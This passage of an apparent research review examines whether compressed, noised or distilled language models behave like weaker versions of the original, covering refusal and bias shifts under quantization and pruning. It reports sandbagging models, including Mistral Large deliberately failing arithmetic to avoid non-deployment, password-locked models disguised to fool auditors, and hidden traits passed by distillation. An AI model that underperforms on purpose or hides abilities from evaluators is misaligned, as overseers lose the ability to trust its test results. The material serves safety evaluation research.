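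| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

Most replies changed, as did up to a tenth of the judgements, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. As with flips on ordinary questions, when replies are close to the boundary, a small disturbance is enough to push them across it. A changed answer to one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a copy has become more or less safe. Kaya counted only changes in the overall rate and used the 8-bit copies as a control.

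At 4 bits, two of the rates clearly moved. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, complied with fewer of the free-start requests than its original (34.8% versus 45.0%). Kaya first noticed the Llama effect on 200 requests and then confirmed it on 400 new ones. A 10.0-point effect in Qwen3-4B shrank to 3.8 points on the new requests and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Stopping after the first 200 requests would probably have greatly overstated the Qwen3-4B effect, if it exists at all.

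The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 800 of the forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which version had written them. These labels gave a shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), in the same direction as the AI judge's labels. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from replies that reached the length limit just as they began to comply, which Kaya counted as harmful and the judge often did not.

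Loss of ability doesn't explain these shifts. Kaya measured how much worse each copy was at predicting the original's own replies to harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least of the three models and had the largest shift. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged all three models more than any other format did, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Kaya didn't run an ordinary ability test, so another measure of ability might predict the shifts better.

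Llama's 4-bit copy seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in a certain style, rather than better at recognizing harm. It complied with fewer disguised harmful requests than the original, but when Kaya gave both models harmless requests written in the same style, the copy refused 15.2% of them and the original 9.5%. The copy refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original did. This comparison was exploratory and covers only 210 requests, but it is consistent with the drop in compliance. An overseer with the same fault might flag harmless work because of its wording.

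### Separating the error from its size

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits moves some up and others down. Perhaps any disturbance of the same size would make Llama more cautious and Qwen2.5 more compliant. The direction of the shift would then be a property of the model, and a developer could learn it once and apply it to every copy. Alternatively, the shift could depend on which weights move up and which move down.

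Kaya separated these explanations with matched perturbations, which are changes to the weights of the same size as the rounding error but with a different pattern. Suppose three weights are 0.12, 0.31 and −0.07, and the allowed values are 0.05 apart. Rounding changes them by −0.02, −0.01 and +0.02. The controls change them in other ways:

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
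| Original | 0.12 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| Rounded | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Shuffled error | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gaussian error | 0.125 | 0.336 | −0.084 |
| Mirrored error | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Half the error | 0.11 | 0.305 | −0.06 |
| Twice the error | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.03 |

The shuffled version uses the same three errors in a different order. The Gaussian version replaces them with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled to the same total size. The mirrored version moves each weight as far as rounding does, but in the opposite direction. The remaining two versions keep the pattern of the errors and change only their size.

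Kaya built these versions for the two models that had shifted, each in the test where the shift appeared. The changes in compliance, in percentage points, were:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
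| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The direction of each shift depends mainly on the particular rounding error. The real copies shifted Qwen2.5 upwards and Llama downwards, while random versions with errors of the same size averaged much smaller shifts of +0.4 and −1.1 points. The mirrored error, which is exactly as large as the real one, moved both estimates the other way. Scaling the real error up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion, as expected if rounding had moved the model a short distance along a particular path.

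The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5 than for Llama. Llama shifted by −10.3 points with the real error and +3.7 points with the mirrored error. Half the difference, −7.0 points, is the part of the real shift that reverses with the error, and the remaining −3.3 points don't reverse. Up to a third of Llama's shift could therefore be a general response to being disturbed. The three shuffled versions also averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Neither mirrored result is statistically significant by itself, and six random draws per model give only a rough idea of the effect of random disturbances.

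Random damage can make individual copies of a model more or less compliant even when the average change is near zero. One Gaussian version of Llama complied 6.5 points more often than the original, while a shuffled version with the same amount of damage complied 7.3 points less often. Both differences are larger than chance in the choice of prompts would explain.

This would explain why audits of different quantization methods disagree. Each method produces different errors, and Kaya found that the errors from other methods had little in common with those from plain rounding. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). 4-bit GGUF reproduced neither, even though plain rounding to the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 22.7 points, while that of Kaya's AWQ copy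 of what appears to be the same model barely changed. The two studies used different prompts and different quantization software, so knowing which method was used isn't enough to predict how a copy will behave.

The half-error version of Llama had lost so little of its ability to predict text that Kaya thinks an ordinary quality check would probably miss the decline. Yet the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

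### Little change inside, large changes outside

Researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier work had traced refusal in chat models largely to one direction in their internal state. That state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful requests tend to move the point one way along this direction, and harmless requests the other way. Removing the part of the state that lies along this direction makes a model stop refusing.

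This direction hardly changes in quantized copies, which suggests that quantization does not weaken refusal by scrambling it. Directions are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In Kadadekar's study, the similarity stayed above 0.97 (an angle of less than about 14 degrees) in every quantized copy tested, including those whose refusals had collapsed. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kaya, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found values above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ copies.

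The cosine compares only the line's orientation, so these results are compatible with large changes in behaviour. A quantized copy can keep the same line but place a given request at a different point along it. The later parts of the network, which turn the signal into words, may also respond to it differently.

Kaya therefore measured where each prompt fell along the line. In the forced-start test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B had a weaker refusal signal than the original (−0.80), and the mirrored version had a slightly stronger one (+0.13), as its behaviour would suggest. But one of the Gaussian versions weakened the signal almost as much (−0.66) without a clear change in compliance. In the free-start test, the 4-bit copy's signal weakened even more (−1.42), but its behaviour didn't change. The Llama results fit the prediction somewhat better, except that the version with twice the error,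 which refused most, had a weaker signal than the original. A developer could not have used this signal to tell which copies' behaviour had changed.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Prosvirnin and colleagues estimated which words each model was closest to expressing just before it began its reply. They checked how well words about danger and refusal separated dangerous requests from harmless ones that sounded alarming. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Qwen3-8B scored 0.979. Rounding to 8 bits changed the scores of all six models by about 0.01 or less. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.895 to about 0.854, while the scores of the larger ordinary models hardly changed.

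Words that suggest willingness to help became more closely associated with dangerous requests in three of the Qwen3 models after quantization to 4 bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of quantized models, but their own tests of the replies don't support that view. The share of harmful answers stayed the same in one of the three models and fell slightly in the other two. The internal change might matter under more determined attacks, but that is still a hypothesis.

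Kadadekar found that the form of a copy's refusals was a better warning sign than the internal measurements. As copies refused less often, their remaining refusals became longer and opened in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all ten dangerous cases and put 23 of the 45 quantized copies in a low-risk group. Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs using the same copies, so the score needs testing on new ones before anyone relies on it.

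### Bias that disappears in the average

Social bias shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with a stable average but unstable individual answers. Hua and colleagues made 50 quantized copies of ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ran them on 13 bias benchmarks. Some benchmarks use questions about two people without enough information to answer them, so any answer except "can't be determined" relies on a stereotype. In others, the model writes freely.

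After correction for multiple tests, only 11.4% of the overall bias measures changed significantly, and those were about equally likely to rise or fall. Even where the overall measure didn't change significantly, up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased. The 21% comes from a conversation test in which another model judged which replies were biased. That model wrongly flagged many replies as biased on two of the other writing tests, so figures of this kind may be too high. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, which don't need such a judge, 13–14% of answers switched. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports much higher switching rates after heavy pruning.

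As on ordinary questions, uncertain answers were the most likely to change. Quantized copies changed 10–20% of answers when the original model was very unsure, compared with fewer than 2% on most benchmarks when it was confident. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes. Lower precision also led to more changes. On average, 2% of the overall measures changed significantly at 8 bits and 9–13% at 4 bits, depending on the method.

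The average can also hide opposite effects on different groups, so an overall score near zero doesn't mean that a copy treats each group as the original did. Across all models, quantization changed the share of biased answers about short people by −1.1% and about men by +1.6%. But in the copies of one 14-billion-parameter model, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The extremes among individual copies were −14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men. With so many combinations of model, method and group, some extreme values would occur by chance, so these two are weak evidence about any particular method.

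Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones, and quantization changed how models ranked against each other. On the conversation test, Qwen2.5-3B had the fifth-lowest bias before rounding and the lowest after plain 4-bit rounding. This is a problem if a degraded copy is meant to reproduce a smaller model's biases, because comparing the two original models gives little guidance about how the copy will compare with the smaller one.

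### What a test of the original shows

At 8 bits, a safety test of the original model predicts the copy's overall rates fairly well. Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit copy after correcting for multiple tests, and the largest change in refusal that Kadadekar measured, using the AI judge's labels, was 2.6 points. The exception is Chen and colleagues' test of AWQ, in which the 8-bit copy of Llama-2-7B did almost as badly as the 4-bit one. Even at 8 bits, the original's answer to a particular prompt predicts the copy's answer less reliably, because so many borderline replies change.

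A safety test of the full-precision model is only a starting point for judging a copy quantized to 4 bits or below. It doesn't show whether the copy will refuse more or less, or by how much, and neither does the copy's score on an ordinary ability test. A developer can't rely on a safety test of another 4-bit copy either, because a different quantization method can produce different errors. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantized.

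Each copy therefore needs its own test, on the same prompts as the original and with an 8-bit copy as a control. The test also needs enough prompts to detect small shifts. With 400 prompts, Kaya could measure a shift to within about 4 points, but a trial with 150 was too small to tell whether a control version had reproduced a shift of nearly 5 points. The test should also include harmless requests, so that a copy that refuses everything doesn't pass as safe. None of this requires special equipment. Kaya ran the whole study in about 108 hours on a single desktop-class chip with 16 GB of memory.

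Most of this evidence concerns 4-bit copies. A copy would usually need to be quantized to 3 bits or fewer to stand in for a weaker model in oversight experiments, and the few results available at that precision show larger and less predictable losses. No published study appears to have compared what such a copy refuses with what an independently trained smaller model of equal ability refuses.

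## Safety behaviour under pruning and noise

Early tests suggested that quantization did little harm to safety and pruning did a lot, but later work found that which weights are pruned can matter more than how many, and that noise can raise some models' scores.

### Two ways to halve a model

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model built on the first Llama. To halve each model's memory, they either rounded its weights from 16 bits to 8, using GPTQ or AWQ, or set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, using SparseGPT, Wanda or the simple rule of deleting the smallest weights. The compressed copies took up about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter model, so the natural comparison was with the separately trained 7-billion-parameter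 versions.

Each model received scores from 0 to 100 in eight areas. Five were stereotypes, toxic language, privacy, fairness and ethics. The other three were robustness to adversarial wording, to unfamiliar inputs and to misleading examples in the prompt. MMLU measured general ability.

The smaller models beat the larger ones by more than 5 points in three or four areas, always including fairness. The larger models were consistently better on MMLU, ethics and misleading examples. The 8-bit copies lost less than 3 points on every measure, so they kept the larger models' weaknesses as well as their strengths. The pruned copies lost more than 5 points in at least three areas, and most of their gains and losses were in different areas for different models. Neither method made a 13-billion-parameter model resemble its smaller relative. But the models were matched only in memory, and an 8-bit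 copy is hardly weaker than its original, so this tests compression more than it tests the use of degraded models as stand-ins.

Hong and colleagues then rounded the Llama 2 chat model's weights further. At 4 bits, its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. The 4-bit GPTQ model refused fewer questions than the original and was better at recognizing immoral actions behind evasive wording. The gain disappeared at 3 bits. The 3-bit GPTQ model lost about 8 points on MMLU, but about 30 on unfamiliar inputs and about 50 on toxicity. It responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, while the less compressed versions responded to 10% to 60%.

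Hong and colleagues suspect that the 3-bit GPTQ copy had stopped following instructions, including the standing instruction to avoid toxic content. On a conversation test it scored 2.89 out of 10, compared with 7.00 for the original and 6.42 for the 3-bit AWQ copy. If they are right, the copy's safety fell along with its ability to follow instructions, which MMLU does not measure. 3-bit GPTQ copies that differed only in the random choice of sample texts used to tune the quantizer could also vary by as much as 15 points.

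### A pruned model unlike its smaller relatives

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, repeated the comparison with newer models and also found that, overall, pruning does more harm than quantization. The table shows their scores for the Qwen2.5 models and for a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model from which Wanda removed, again, two of every four weights. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

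| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.8 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 28.3 | 55.2 |
| 7B, half pruned | 82.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 29.9 | 52.0 |
| 3B | 80.1 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 54.9 |
| 1.5B | 77.5 | 40.9 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 64.9 |
| 0.5B | 65.7 | 27.6 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 51.2 |

The pruned copy's average score is closest to that of the smallest model, but their individual scores have little in common. The copy kept the ethics score of a 7-billion-parameter model, while its robustness fell below that of every model in the family, including one with 0.5 billion parameters. The small models' scores don't change steadily with size either. Fairness jumps to 71.8% at 1.5 billion parameters and drops again at 0.5 billion, so even a well-behaved degradation method would have no steady trend to reproduce.

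Averages can hide much larger changes than these. When Lin and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, its average fell by only 4.2 points, but its ethics score fell by 21.7 points and its robustness score by 24.4, while its fairness score doubled from 36.0% to 72.0%. Deleting half a network's weights is unlikely to make it fairer, and a badly damaged model may simply have no consistent preferences left to measure. *LLMCBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of compression methods, has the same weakness. It divides the copy's scores for robustness and truthfulness by the original's, then takes the square root of the average of the squared ratios. A copy that kept 80% of its robustness and gained 17% in truthfulness would score 1.00, the same as the original.

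The results for quantization are puzzling. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B lost only 1.6 points on average at 3 bits with GPTQ, and its ethics score hardly moved. But in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a Qwen3 model of about the same size lost more than half its general ability, and Hong and colleagues had seen 3-bit GPTQ wreck a model nearly nine times as large. Perhaps Lin and colleagues used gentler settings. These trust scores may also depend so little on general ability that a copy can lose much of that ability and keep its scores.

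### Stereotypes and the choice of weights

Rath and Maliakkal compared three rules for choosing which weights to remove from Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini: random choice, smallest weights first, and Wanda. They removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights, then asked the models 12,148 questions about people, five times each. The correct answer was always "unknown", as in some of the benchmarks that Hua and colleagues used. The two wrong answers were a person who fits a stereotype and a person who doesn't.

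Random pruning destroyed the models. With 30% of the weights gone, perplexity exceeded 10,000 and each of the three responses came up about a third of the time. Wanda did far less damage to ordinary text prediction:

| Model | Perplexity at 0%, 50% and 70% pruned | Stereotyped answers at 0%, 50% and 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9, 13.1, 67.7 | 6.5%, 6.5%, 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4, 4.5, 7.1 | 28.2%, 51.9%, 40.5% |
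| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4, 5.7, 19.4 | 14.9%, 14.4%, 38.1% |

At 50% pruning, Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, which would pass an ordinary quality check, but its share of stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%. On questions about income and social class, that share rose from 28% to 59%. Rath and Maliakkal call this a paradox of smart pruning, in which a method that preserves fluency hides the damage it does elsewhere.

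This happened in only one of the three models, though. At the same 50% pruning, Gemma and Phi became noticeably worse at predicting text but no more biased. Deleting Gemma's smallest weights raised its perplexity to 54, six times the original's, but barely changed its stereotyped answers. Perplexity therefore seems to predict very little about bias in either direction.

Guessing could account for the result at 70% pruning that Rath and Maliakkal take as evidence of new bias. On questions where the original model had never given the stereotyped answer in five attempts, the pruned copy gave it at least once in between 48% and 59% of cases. A model that guessed independently among three responses on each attempt would do so on 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%, of the questions. If it guessed once and then repeated itself, the figure would be 33%. The observed range lies between the two.

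At 70% pruning, Gemma appears to be guessing. It chose the stereotyped person 33.2% of the time, "unknown" 33.7%, and the other person 33.1%. Mistral still favoured the stereotype at 70% (40.5% against 33.0% for the other person), but less than at 50%. Its bias grew under moderate pruning and then partly faded under severe pruning. Ability doesn't rise and then fall like this as pruning increases, so a single "amount of weakening" can't describe both ability and bias.

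Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, argue that compression methods keep whatever helps with ordinary tasks. Weights that support refusal or caution may contribute little to those tasks, so a pruning rule can discard them as redundant. Li and colleagues call the resulting change "security drift" and don't assume its direction, since compression may weaken, preserve or strengthen a safeguard. This is more an argument than a measurement, but it implies that pruning by a different criterion should affect safety differently.

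### Pruning aimed at unsafe outputs

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, ran that experiment. They wanted to delete the weights that contribute most to harmful replies, and they worked in four steps:

1. They collected safe and unsafe replies from the model itself, using another model to label them.
2. They gave every weight two scores, one for the unsafe replies and one for the safe ones. Each score is a version of Wanda's, but it counts only the signals that occur while the model is writing its reply.
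3. They divided the first score by the second. A weight that scores 6 on unsafe replies and 2 on safe ones has a ratio of 3, so it is a better candidate for deletion than one that scores 20 on both.
4. They removed a tenth of the weights in one component of the network, recalculated the scores and repeated the process until at least 3% of the model's weights were gone. At each round they kept several candidate versions and continued with the best.

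For comparison, they also removed 3% in a single pass, spread evenly over the network. The results for Mistral-7B were:

| Version | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% removed step by step | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Deleting weights made this model much safer by the usual measure, but it also doubled the number of harmless requests the model refused, so part of the gain comes from refusing more often in general. The trade-off was better on Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Its unsafe replies fell from 24.2% to 4.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 17.7% to 25.3%. The method also worked on an 8-bit copy of Mistral-7B, where unsafe replies fell from 20.7% to 3.8%.

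The two pruned versions of Mistral-7B lost about the same number of weights, yet one could still hold a conversation and the other barely could, so the share of weights removed gives little information about what a model can still do. Si and colleagues also found that the successful version could still recognize unsafe requests. Pruning had changed its responses to them, shifting probability from harmful replies towards refusals. Someone who wanted to weaken refusals could presumably swap the two scores and look for the weights behind them.

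### Noise and refusals

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that noise may degrade a model unevenly, even though it has no target. It lists noise in the weights, noise in the activations (the signals that pass through the network), rounding and hardware faults as changes that may be enough to weaken safety behaviour, although none of them is an attack.

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several openly available models. The noise raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%, and deeper safety training gave no extra protection. The same noise left the models' step-by-step reasoning largely intact.

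This seems to conflict with Kaya's matched perturbations, in which random changes to the weights, no larger than rounding error, barely changed the average compliance rate. But Kaya's experiment added noise to weights and the other added it to activations, and the amounts of noise aren't comparable. A small random disturbance may leave the average refusal rate unchanged while a larger one lowers it. Finding out whether some amount of noise makes a model weaker but leaves it equally well behaved would require measuring refusals and reasoning on the same models across the full range of noise levels.

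An overseer weakened with activation noise may be able to detect the noise, whereas a smaller model has no such disturbance to notice. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers applied one of the two disturbances while a model processed target sentences in a prompt, then asked it a two-option question. According to the title, models recognized the disturbances. However, the researchers disturbed only the target sentences, so the rest of the prompt could serve as a clean reference. A model with noise applied throughout would lack that reference and might not notice anything unusual.

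### When noise raises scores

Noise has a surprising effect on models that underperform on purpose, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous skill from regulators, or a model might give wrong answers because it has information that high scores will have unwelcome consequences. Either way, a test understates what the model can do.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposed detecting sandbagging by making random changes to a model's weights. These changes should almost never make a model much better if it isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, they might disrupt whatever suppresses its performance before they damage the underlying ability, which would raise its score.

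The experiments used three ways to make models underperform. Some models were told to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to behave like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the third set-up, Mistral Large was told to do its best, but read in a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic.

Tice and colleagues then added bell-curve noise to the weights. They raised its standard deviation in 100 small steps up to 0.01, beyond which the models became incoherent, and repeated the whole series five times with new random numbers. They summarized each test as an improvement ratio:

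improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

A selection of the results:

| Model | Test | Ratio, normal | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Academic knowledge | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | School science | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | School mathematics | 1.14 | 1.80 |
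| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, developer's note | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Picking the best of several hundred noisy versions would make any model look a little better, which probably explains why the ratios for normal models are usually slightly above 1. The ratios for underperforming models are far larger. A simple classifier using only this ratio could distinguish normal from underperforming models with 96.2% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

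Some of the largest ratios are weaker evidence of hidden ability than they appear. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3-medium started below 10%. Guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%. A model that scores 8% because it avoids the right answers would triple its score if noise reduced it to guessing, without revealing any hidden ability.

The mathematics results are better evidence, because guessing hardly helps when the model has to produce a number. The clearest case is Mistral Large, which solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise, and its written reasoning described giving wrong answers to stay under the threshold. Two noisy versions solved all 30, going straight to the problem without commenting on the developer's note. Thirty problems is a small test and these were the best of many versions, but a model can't solve 30 out of 30 problems like these by luck,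 so the original model must already have had the ability.

Tice and colleagues say only that noise sometimes disrupts deliberate underperformance while other capabilities survive in part. One plausible reason the underperformance breaks down first is that failing on purpose takes extra steps. The model has to pick up the reason for failing, connect it to the present question and give an answer other than its usual one, and a disturbance at any step would restore the usual answer. Tice and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker on harder tests, such as software engineering, where the ability itself may be as fragile as the underperformance.

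This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a weaker overseer by adding noise. With noise added, Mistral Large scored higher and no longer acted on the developer's note, whereas a good stand-in would be slightly less able and keep the same tendencies. Noise removed a desirable tendency, refusal, in the experiments of Shahani and colleagues and an undesirable one here, but in both cases much of the ability remained. A damaged copy may therefore have about the same ability as the original but different tendencies.

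### Later tests of the method

The signal was less reliable when people tried to defeat it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, underperforming unless a hidden trigger appeared in their input. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first round, it classified one of the five models correctly and named one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy.

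The red team trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to match the word probabilities of the 8-billion-parameter version whenever Cedar's password was missing. Its mistakes then resembled those of the small model, even on tasks outside this training. So a close match to a smaller model's answers doesn't prove that a stand-in is weak, although it would normally count in the stand-in's favour.

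Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were which. It sometimes raised the scores of the sandbagging models, but it also did so when the trigger had already unlocked a model's full ability, so an increase is poor evidence that a model was hiding ability. Searching over many noisy versions also takes a lot of compute. They list noise among the techniques that showed promise, but found no strong evidence that it would have let the blue team win.

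Training the models worked better than degrading them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was more useful for removing underperformance than for detecting it. In the second round, when training was allowed, the blue team caught Cedar but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

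*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trains models to conceal vulnerabilities, and the designers know in advance which methods testers will use to extract the information. One method is to add weight noise, scaled to 1% of the overall size of each weight matrix. A tendency designed to survive such methods may not be the first thing to break. Whether damage removes a hidden tendency therefore depends on the tendency's origin as well as the amount of damage, so a developer who doesn't know the origin can't assume that a noisy copy has lost the tendency.

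## What distilled students inherit

A distilled student can inherit more from the original model (its teacher) than the skills a developer wants, including preferences that nobody can find by reading the teacher's outputs. This can happen even when the student is a separate network, often a much smaller one, that learns from the teacher only through those outputs. That separation makes the student look like the best candidate for a stand-in that is weak in the ordinary way, since pruned or noised models keep most of the original's weights and, unsurprisingly, some of its tendencies.

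### How closely students match their teachers

Early work on distillation mostly measured whether it made students more accurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) also measured fidelity, which is how often a student's predictions match its teacher's. On handwritten digits, a small image classifier with enough training data agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On photographs in 100 categories, a larger student agreed much less often, even though it had the same design as its teacher and could in principle have copied it perfectly. This student had been more accurate than its teacher because it copied the teacher imperfectly, so more training data brought their predictions closer together but made the student less accurate.

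High agreement between a student and its teacher can also mislead, because even two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must both be right on at least 70% of the questions. A fair test of inheritance therefore needs a second student for comparison, one that had a different teacher or none.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, made such a comparison in particle physics, using classifiers that decide whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. They trained five small student designs with each of six teachers, and also without a teacher. All 30 distilled students separated top-quark sprays from others better than the same design trained without a teacher, and a distilled student with 2,000 parameters matched a model with 2.1 million. The students also copied their teachers' errors, including those that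 only their own teacher made.

If language models behave the same way, a distilled student will be stronger than an independently trained model of its size and will share more of the original's mistakes. Its accuracy won't indicate how closely it resembles the original. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well student language models perform and how often they agree with their teachers.

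Students can inherit overconfidence as well. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% and was right 44.7% of the time. Its student, trained to match its probabilities, had an average confidence of 48% and was right 26.6% of the time. Another student, which learned from a small classifier that read the teacher's internal signals, had a confidence of 35.5%, much closer to its accuracy of 29.4%. Whether a student inherits overconfidence seems to depend on which of the teacher's signals it imitates.

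Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information, such as a worked solution. On science questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. They call the result a trap of severe overconfidence, because the student learns the certainty of a model that has seen the answer. In these figures, though, the model was already badly overconfident before distillation, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by 10.6 points but did not close it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the transfer of calibration to smaller students that act as agents largely untested.

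### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which works like this:

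1. A standing instruction tells a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that isn't a plain list of numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a model that had no instruction.

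When a teacher model names owls as its favourite animal, students trained on numbers it generates name owls more often. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher generated computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

The replication confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In the largest example, a Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait. Looking for suspicious numbers would probably not have revealed the preference, since a simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of number list apart scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

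Students may inherit the topic of a teacher's preference without the preference itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students' internal representations shifted towards a trait in much the same way whether the teacher loved it, hated it or merely thought about it. A student may become more likely to mention owls, for example, without acquiring the teacher's attitude to them. Inheriting only the topic of a teacher's hidden goal would be far less worrying than inheriting the goal.

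### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains some of this. Suppose two models have identical weights, and one of them, the teacher, takes a small training step that gives it a trait. The other, the student, then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that a small enough step can't move the student away from the teacher, measured by the loss the teacher was trained to reduce.

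A model with two weights shows why. Its output is

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

In both models, the weights w₁ and w₂ start at 1, and training on the trait raises the teacher's w₁ to 1.2. Both models then receive the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The teacher outputs 4.2 and the student outputs 4.0, so the student is 0.2 too low. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the shortfall times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the student's w₁ rises by 0.02 and its w₂ by 0.06. The student's w₁ has moved in the same direction as the teacher's, although the input was unrelated to the trait.

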